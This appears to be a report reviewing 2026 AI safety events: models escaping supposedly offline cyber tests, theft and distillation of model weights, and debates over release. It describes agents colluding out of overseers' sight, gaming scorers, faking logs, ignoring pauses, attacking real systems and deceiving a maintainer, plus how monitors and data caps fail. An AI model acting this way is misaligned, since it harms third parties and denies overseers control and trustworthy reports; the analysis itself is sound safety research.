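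OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product while Anthropic was about to go public and several companies were competing for the same customers. Zeff calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. The decision is hard to explain if OpenAI only wanted to sell as much as possible as soon as possible.

The sacrifice was probably modest, however. OpenAI still had the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, and launched its Dots agents on it the day after the news broke. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. Customers therefore waited perhaps a month or two longer than planned for an improved model. Some of OpenAI's spending on GPT-6.1 may also have helped it build GPT-6.2.

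The faults would also have been bad for business. Few people would keep paying for an agent that lied about what it had done, or that used their accounts without permission while they were asleep, so a company has a financial reason to fix such faults. Customers are much less likely to object to a model that works well for them but helps somebody else break into a hospital's computers. Withholding a model of that kind, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, is stronger evidence that a company will put safety ahead of sales.

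Anthropic also lost sales by limiting what customers could do with models already on the market. The US government wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose, which Anthropic refused because it would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded in February by announcing a ban on Anthropic's products across the federal government, as Nolan recounts, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

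This position cost Anthropic government contracts, and the company told investors that the dispute could also lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. But the dispute was about how a model could be used, so it is only indirect evidence about how the company decides when to release one. Anthropic's revenue also more than tripled between the first and third quarters, so the company could replace the lost business many times over.

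In all of these 2026 cases, the company could still sell an older model or sell the same model to other customers, and none involved letting a rival stay ahead for long. A developer would face a much harder test if it had to keep its best model off the market for a year while a competitor sold one just as good. Anthropic came closest to doing that in 2022, when it had no public shareholders and no $895 billion of computing to pay for.

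## How models reached the internet from sealed tests in 2026

A model can reach the outside world before its developer releases it to customers. In 2026, models from at least four developers got into strangers' computers during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through a service the company let them use. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google already had internet access because a testing company had left its machines online by mistake.

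### OpenAI's agents and the package server

The Hugging Face break-in began with a test called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Agents repeatedly found flaws in Artifactory, the package server described earlier, and these flaws let them reach the internet.

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and are in universal time.

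| Date (2026) | Event | Days since first access |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents first reach the internet through Artifactory | 0 |
| June 27 | A security tool detects agents scanning the research network, but the test continues | 32 |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of Artifactory, and shut it down | 40 |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server | 43 |
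| July 11 | Agents extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers, then run commands on them | 46 |
| July 13 | The attack on Hugging Face ends | 48 |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | 54 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | 55 |

The agents lost their connection for only two or three of those 54 days. OpenAI brought the rebuilt server online early on July 6 and restarted the tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8, 47 hours after the rebuild. A little over three days later, they got the first secrets out of Hugging Face. OpenAI's alert came eight days after that.

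Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew it was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to find out whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using forbidden internet access and exchanging messages with other agents. On June 27, staff traced the network scanning to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory to communicate and reach other machines, but advised that the test did not need to stop. Stopping it then would have given OpenAI two weeks to secure the server before the attack on Hugging Face. On July 5 staff found an unauthorised administrator account on Artifactory, but the leaders handling the incident did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. People noticed a real problem each time, so a faster alarm would not have been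 enough.

Even on July 19, OpenAI took five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the tests. During that time, agents read 956 secrets from the company's cloud storage for passwords and keys, and took over a machine running Artifactory.

The repairs in early July failed partly because they were narrow. OpenAI removed the shared credential, blocked the functions that agents had abused and limited the requests they could make. But Artifactory could still contact the internet, and agents found another flaw in it. OpenAI had also trained the research model behind most of the attack during the weeks when agents could use Artifactory to communicate and get online. Although rebuilding the server erased the old messages, the model retained what it had learned.

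### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use with more safeguards.

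Agents could see traces of one another's package requests in Artifactory. On July 8 one of them, stuck on an impossible task, began leaving messages there in folder names. Within hours more than 50 agents had joined in.

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because nobody can exploit the named flaw in the way the task requires. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. This could be right even though models had solved 78% of them, because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent got it, so models may have passed some impossible tasks in unintended ways.

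Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each flag. They began looking for ways to deceive it, and attacked Hugging Face hoping to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version didn't check how they got the flags, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

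OpenAI (2026) describes looking up solutions online as a main cause of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think learning about the scorer was a more important motive, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. On either account, the agents were trying to cheat on a test and had no wider aim of harming Hugging Face.

The agents were surprisingly well organised. One handed out hundreds of assignments, including orders to recruit agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets. The recruiters persuaded these agents to try experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing but might help the rest. The agents also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause.

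Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task, and joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as permission. A few others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

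Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, quotes Green comparing the messages to a computer worm. Agents in separate sandboxes left instructions that changed what other agents did. Personal agents could pass on instructions the same way through email or shared documents, without a shared package server.

The agents also tampered with the record of their work. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had replaced the output of some commands with false text. These replacements were small tests, apparently meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI's technical report states that no observed attempt altered the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read.

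The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and only six days on site. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. The main numbers are more reliable than the descriptions of individual agents' behaviour, because the investigators could check the numbers against the stored messages.

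### A testing company's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents, covering six runs. All three happened in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks.

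In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but not which computers it was allowed to attack. But Irregular's environment was online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude could therefore reach real computers without having to break through any barrier, and had been told to attack what it found.

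Neither company was watching these runs closely enough to notice. OpenAI received warnings but misjudged them, while Anthropic received none. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, about three months before the review. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

A later search found a fourth incident, from January. The table shows what each model did and how it responded to signs that its targets were real.

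| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then argued that it was in a simulation |
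| An unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

Claude Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was online. To publish a package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, it needed an account, so it tried to find money for a phone number and eventually signed up with a free email address. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that the scene was staged. Fifteen real systems installed the package in about an hour before PyPI's security software removed it.

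Anthropic's first review missed the January incident because the AI agent that selected transcripts to check left out a group of tests that were also online. Staff found the missing group in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a closer look. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

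The search found all the known cases, which is reassuring, but the reviewer and the model under review were both Claude. When Anthropic tested one of its new monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor read the model's reasoning and wrongly concluded that the incident was a simulation. A reviewer that reads the same reasoning could make the same mistake in a case nobody has found yet.

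### The same mistake at other companies

Irregular's environments also gave internet access to models from Meta, Google and OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta confirmed its model broke into another organisation's system. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. An OpenAI model attacked a real website because the site's address matched the name of the fictional target, much as Claude Opus 4.7 had done. This incident was separate from the Hugging Face attack.

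Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Willison. In one case it guessed passwords, and in the others it used credentials it had found in public code. Google says Gemini stopped in every case once it determined that it had entered a real company's system.

Developers hire outside testers partly to get an independent check, but in this case four developers relied on the same firm to keep their tests offline. A mistake at that firm could therefore affect much of the industry at once.

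Anthropic's withheld model, Claude Mythos Preview, also escaped a sandbox during testing, but a simulated user had told it to try. The escape is therefore better evidence of the model's ability than of its willingness to break rules.

Other incidents involved agents that had permission to use the web. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said nothing for weeks about agents that had turned the site into a message board. Outside researchers later reported that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May. Google knew about the Gemini incidents in July but did not disclose them until the newspaper asked in September. Companies did not volunteer all of these cases, so there are probably others the public does not know about.

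### Bad behaviour or bad configuration?

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to misalignment (behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend). Its prompts had told Claude that the internet was unavailable, and Claude repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later changed its assessment, deciding that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It said that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessly pursued a task even when this could cause harm.

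The change is based largely on experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and altered the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the target was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown individual results without the rest of the transcript. This suggests that Mythos 5 could understand the evidence but interpreted it less honestly when it had a task to finish.

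The experiments also weakened the evidence that newer models might behave better. In July, Anthropic had pointed out that only the newest of the three models stopped by itself. But when researchers reran that model from earlier points in its transcript, it usually continued the attack. Opus 4.7, which had knowingly attacked a real company, became much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation.

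Anthropic then tested models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would do this on the real internet. That rate is still far too high for a developer to rely on the model to avoid harmful actions if the network is open by mistake.

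The operational explanation is also correct, but incomplete. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. But the connection did not determine what the models did with it, since Gemini reportedly stopped when it recognised a real company and Opus 4.7 did not.

Misalignment is easier to establish in OpenAI's case. Nobody had told its agents that Hugging Face was part of a simulation, and many of them wrote that attacking it was wrong. Their instructions were to use only the specified flaw. OpenAI describes their behaviour as misaligned and calls the incident a "warning shot" about possible loss of control.

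Poor engineering can also cause misalignment, which makes the two explanations harder to separate. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems, and was more prone to do so than before that training. Anthropic had found problems in more than 10% of its training environments during a review that spring. OpenAI also found that faulty tasks can teach a model to misbehave. A faulty network can later give such a model the opportunity to do so.

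### What the developers changed

OpenAI has limited outbound access from its research clusters to a small set of approved destinations. Risky code must now run in a virtual machine behind two independent layers of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster. An agent that takes over a package server should therefore still face a barrier that the server cannot change. These changes address the weakness the agents used in July.

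OpenAI also extended its monitoring to its most capable models whenever they use tools in tests or training. The system checks a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

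If OpenAI meets both targets, it will pause a dangerous run within about an hour of detecting it. A pause that fast would have made a difference in July, when the agents took more than 11 hours to go from getting the first of Hugging Face's secrets to running commands on its servers. On July 19, they reached OpenAI's stored secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert.

The new rule about when to pause may prove more useful than the speed. On June 27, staff correctly identified what the agents were doing and let them continue. The new rule would have required staff to stop the run, because the alarm was real. OpenAI is also building tools to shut down every test of a given type at once, and eventually wants the most serious alerts to stop a run automatically.

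Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to keep cyber tests offline by default, check the network before each evaluation, and confirm that every task has a solution. It also asks them to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, so that they find weaknesses before running the test thousands of times.

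The wording of prompts has changed too. Anthropic recommends an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model it has no access. The instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, whereas the false claim could lead the model to treat everything it encounters as simulated. Neither wording may stop a model that persistently tries to get online, but the change is easy to make.

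### Whether to connect cyber tests on purpose

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately connected its tests to the internet. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, with safeguards switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

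In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when somebody objected in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. On July 28, three days after the behaviour began, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its network and stopped all the runs within an hour.

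This case weakens the idea that honesty about the internet connection would solve the problem. AISI's agents had no unexpected connection to explain away, yet some still targeted real people. They may have thought those people were part of the exercise, and AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone. Some had received a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but others behaved the same way even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

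Some security specialists still want to connect tests to the internet, with more control. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that this would reverse technology companies' generation-long practice of isolating dangerous software. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argues that testers need to get as close as possible to the real threat to find out what a model can do. A real attacker can look up documentation, download tools and search for leaked passwords. A model that fails a sealed test might succeed with those resources, and a developer who relied on the test would then release it with too few safeguards.

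Lahav has a commercial interest in realistic testing, and his company's mistakes caused several of the incidents, but the argument is sound. Realism covers several different needs, though, and few of them require the live internet. AISI had given agents internet access partly so that they could download tools, but testers could supply most tools and documentation from stored copies, and could plant leaked passwords in a simulated company. Testing whether a model can deceive a stranger does require the live internet, but a tester can't ethically do that without the stranger's consent.

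AISI still allows tests with internet access but now requires staff to justify that access each time. Anthropic will consider allowing it when outside groups test unreleased models, if the testers can reliably detect and stop any action beyond the agreed targets. That condition is sensible, but a monitor must act before the harmful request leaves the network. AISI's alert arrived after agents had contacted real people.

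The security expert Bruce Schneier concludes that policy should shift from containment to defence. The strongest reason is that careful developers can contain only their own models. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have similar hacking abilities soon, and their users may use them for deliberate attacks. Better defences would protect a hospital or a software library from those attacks as well as from a model that escapes a test.

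Some defences worked in these incidents. PyPI's software removed the malicious package, and an attentive maintainer rejected the malicious code. But agents still ran commands on 41 server processes at Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security staff, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Improving security at every such organisation will take years, whereas only a few developers still hold the most capable models, and they can check their own test networks this week. Abandoning containment now would remove the easier protection before outside organisations are ready to defend themselves.

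## Theft and copying of models through network access

An attacker who breaks into a developer's network may be able to copy the model itself, then run it without the developer's safeguards. A rival who can't break in can still open accounts on the service the developer sells to the public and train its own model on the answers.

### How long it takes to copy the weights

A frontier model's weights take up a lot of storage, which helps the defender. The research organisation RAND (2024) put some frontier models at a terabyte (a trillion bytes) or more. Each byte contains 8 bits, so the time needed to send a file over a network is:

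time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

Copying a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 9 days at 10 megabits per second. A developer can therefore slow a thief down by capping how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

The delay helps only if somebody uses it to stop the theft. On July 19, 2026, OpenAI took five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping its runaway tests. In that time, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model about 25 times at 10 gigabits per second, but only 2.5% of it at 10 megabits per second. OpenAI's agents had internet access for more than 50 days that summer. In 50 days, a thief could take five full copies even at the lower speed.

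Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic called the limits preliminary and gave no figure for them. It expects eventually to set them low enough that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the rest of its network. To set the limits, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems. OpenAI's network changes after July 2026 mainly restrict where traffic can go, rather than how much data can leave.

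### What weakens a cap

An imperfect copy of a model can still be useful to a thief. According to RAND, models still work fairly well when each weight is stored in only 4 bits instead of the usual 16. Many models also consist of parts that specialise in different inputs, so a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND recommends assuming that a thief would need to copy at most a tenth of the model's full size. At 10 megabits per second, that would take at most 22 hours instead of the 9 days needed for the full model.

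Several small allowances can also add up to a large one. In one of RAND's examples, up to 50 approved researchers may each take 1 gigabyte of output a month from a machine holding the weights. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte, but a thief who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or two months if a tenth of the data were enough. The cap also doesn't protect a second copy of the weights on a less secure computer.

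A patient thief can avoid setting off an alarm by copying a model slowly. But rivals usually overtake a model within months, so a copy that takes years to steal has little commercial value. A cap on outgoing data only has to delay the thief until the model is outdated, although an outdated model may still be dangerous.

Insiders can avoid the network by carrying the weights out on a storage device. RAND therefore suggests limiting how many people can work with the weights and allowing no more than 20 to copy them. Some experts it interviewed thought even general access should be limited to a few dozen people, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

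A cap also can't protect the research ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

Serving the public makes a low cap on outgoing data much harder to set. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users got 20 answers a week, averaging 2,000 bytes each, OpenAI would send out 48 terabytes a week, enough for 48 copies of a one-terabyte model. If 100 sites shared this work equally, each would still send out a terabyte about every two weeks. A cap high enough for normal service would therefore give little protection against a thief who had taken over a site and could disguise the weights as answers.

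Some of RAND's experts thought caps were extremely useful and hardly affected legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups could be right about different systems. A cluster used only for training needs to send out little besides logs and results, but one that serves customers must constantly send out answers.

Thiergart and colleagues would enforce the cap on outgoing data in hardware and reduce how much needs to be sent, for example by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers. They acknowledge that this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must leave. Their design doesn't serve the public, which would be the hardest case.

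### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to the attackers a system can probably withstand. The limits below apply RAND's suggestions to a one-terabyte model.

| Level | Attackers | Limit on data leaving |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attackers | None |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Under 10 GB a year, in one option for staff who run their own code on the weights |
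| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | About 50 GB a year across all network connections, enforced in hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 50 GB a month by any means, with several people approving each transfer |

The SL5 limit applies to a network with no outside connection, so it is stricter than it looks next to the SL4 limit. Data can leave only on devices such as optical discs, each able to hold no more than a hundredth of the weights, and RAND expects such transfers to be rare. SL5 also requires supervision of everyone who enters, as well as eight independent layers of security, each of which should keep the weights safe even if all the others fail.

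RAND makes an exception for models that serve customers. The models' weights could stay inside tamper-proof hardware that runs the model but has no function for outputting the weights. This hardware still needed development in 2024, when RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. RAND also thought that standard products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

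RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured a related technology, confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read. The technology was still incomplete in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for some of the protection, and that commercial designs aren't meant to stop physical attacks.

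According to *Security*, AI companies do not publicly state which of RAND's levels they have reached. Anthropic has come fairly close to doing so. Its 2025 protections include more than 100 security controls and are designed mainly to stop non-state attackers, which corresponds roughly to SL3. But SL3 also covers insiders, and Anthropic said it still needed to improve its defences against the more sophisticated ones.

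Security chiefs and staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft SL5 standard. This shows the companies are interested in SL5, but the standard aims only to let them reach it within six months of deciding to, by 2028 or 2029.

Outsiders can't easily check a company's progress. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies, including their commitments to prevent theft. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. These scores cover many kinds of risk and measure written commitments, so a company with a low score could still have strong security. But Stelling and colleagues found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

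### How distillation works

A cap on outbound traffic cannot stop distillation, because the cap has to let the model's answers through. To distil a model, a company collects a large set of tasks, such as programming problems, sends them to the stronger model, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This works better if the answers include the stronger model's reasoning, because the weaker model can then learn the steps as well as the result. The company can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's answers during reinforcement learning.

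Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that secretly distil a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of service. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese companies have gained access through resellers that operate thousands of accounts, often with false identities or stolen payment cards.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). Each account averaged about 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic identified the campaigns partly from patterns across accounts, such as variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of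 times. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes larger campaigns. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
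| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | More than 1,500 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Better detection may explain part of the increase. The companies' totals also cover different lengths of time. For example, DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

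Some companies obtained their data less directly. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented its answers as their own models', and saved exchanges for training. Those customers could not have known that their data was going to an American company. One customer exposed working credentials for a Russian government database.

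US security agencies made similar accusations in a joint advisory on September 8. The advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names six companies and lists Claude and models from OpenAI, Google and xAI among their targets.

### Defences and their cost to honest users

Anthropic uses classifiers to look for signs of distillation, and tries to link suspicious accounts to one organisation so that it can ban them together. But any such system will sometimes flag honest customers. At a company with 100 million subscribers, a detector that wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand would flag 100,000 innocent people, about four times the total number of fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure. People who use a model heavily or send it many similar prompts, such as researchers running experiments, are the most likely to be flagged.

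Identity checks make fraudulent accounts more expensive to create. Anthropic can require them when it detects signs of abuse, and it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security researchers and startups, because distillers often exploited the programmes for these groups. These checks require honest applicants to give up some privacy and may delay their access.

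Another defence is to hide the model's full reasoning, and Claude now shows only a summary. The summary is less useful for training another model, but honest users also lose details that could help them find a mistake. Distillers found ways around this. The API returned a coded reference to the full reasoning for use in later requests, and DeepSeek and Moonshot started new sessions and got Claude to turn the reference back into text. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, then used the few techniques that worked on a larger scale.

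With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. Attackers often made such changes to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. The restriction could inconvenience developers who edit earlier messages for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long conversation.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This is the most troubling proposal because a customer who is wrongly suspected may rely on worse answers without knowing they have been altered, whereas a banned customer knows about the ban and can appeal. The agencies also report that sophisticated distillers test the quality of answers to detect countermeasures, so they may notice the change sooner than an honest customer would.

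Stronger defences at one company can also push distillers towards another. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable and gave up because of the model's safeguards. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Withholding a model therefore seems to be the most reliable defence, but it also harms honest users the most, because they get no access.

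### How much distillers gain

Whether these costs are worthwhile depends partly on how much distillation improves the copying companies' models. The US agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured its role in China's wider AI industry. A Reuters review in November found Chinese developers training smaller models on American models' answers, but News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026) says it is uncertain how common this is and how much it matters.

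The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek also conflict. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 was released early that year. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but could not have used them for the original R1.

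Whether Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from an American model is disputed. In July 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence that it had, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Seven weeks later, the agencies stated that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can make real technical advances and also train on a competitor's answers.

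The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gains from them. Zhipu used most of the exchanges that Anthropic counted in one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, which could speed up its research even if none of Claude's answers were used as training data. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list several other ways Chinese companies benefit from American technology, including smuggled chips, espionage and purchased training tasks. They consider the influence of distillation "plausibly significant" and think it deserves attention partly because it is easier to fix.

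The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which found in its own experiments that distillation could substantially improve a model's programming, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Anthropic did not publish the size of the improvement, and it has an interest in the result as a competitor and as a supporter of restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Companies' efforts to evade bans also suggest that they find the data valuable. But buying answers is cheap compared with training a frontier model, so even a modest improvement could justify the effort.

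A better test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the distilled data and one without, and compare them. The Chinese companies could do this with their own data, but they have little reason to publish the results. Anthropic could repeat its experiments with the exchanges it recorded and publish the scores. Those scores could help other developers decide how much inconvenience to impose on honest customers, though they would not show what else a company like Moonshot contributed to its model.

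Distillation could make a model more dangerous even if the overall improvement is small. Anthropic found that it can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with both. The original model's safeguards do not transfer to the new one.

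## What public use adds to oversight and what it takes away

Selling a model to the public gives access to distillers, who train other models on its outputs. It also lets hundreds of millions of people use the model, and they may find faults its developer missed. OpenAI has long argued that this makes gradual release safer than perfecting a model in private. Critics answer that each launch pushes rivals to hurry, and that the faults users help to find also harm the public.

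### The argument over gradual release

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, gives two reasons for releasing weaker models on the way to stronger ones. The company learns from running them, so less depends on getting the most powerful system right the first time. People and governments also get time to see what AI does, adjust the economy and write rules while the stakes are fairly low. OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the harm from releases, such as helping criminals or speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits.

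Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* tied the argument to an assumption about how AI improves. If AI will jump suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world, developers can learn little about dangerous future models from today's, and the best preparation is to practise caution early. OpenAI says it held back GPT-2 in 2019 for that reason. If AI improves steadily, the best way to make the next model safe is to study the current one in use. OpenAI now holds this view and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It still expects that some future models may be too risky for general release, in which case it might give only trusted users access, or release things the AI had made instead of the AI itself.

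Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in a post about safety and alignment. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the post pushed OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, also defended the caution over GPT-2. The model turned out to be harmless, but nobody knew that beforehand, and a staged release let OpenAI find out while it could still halt the rollout.

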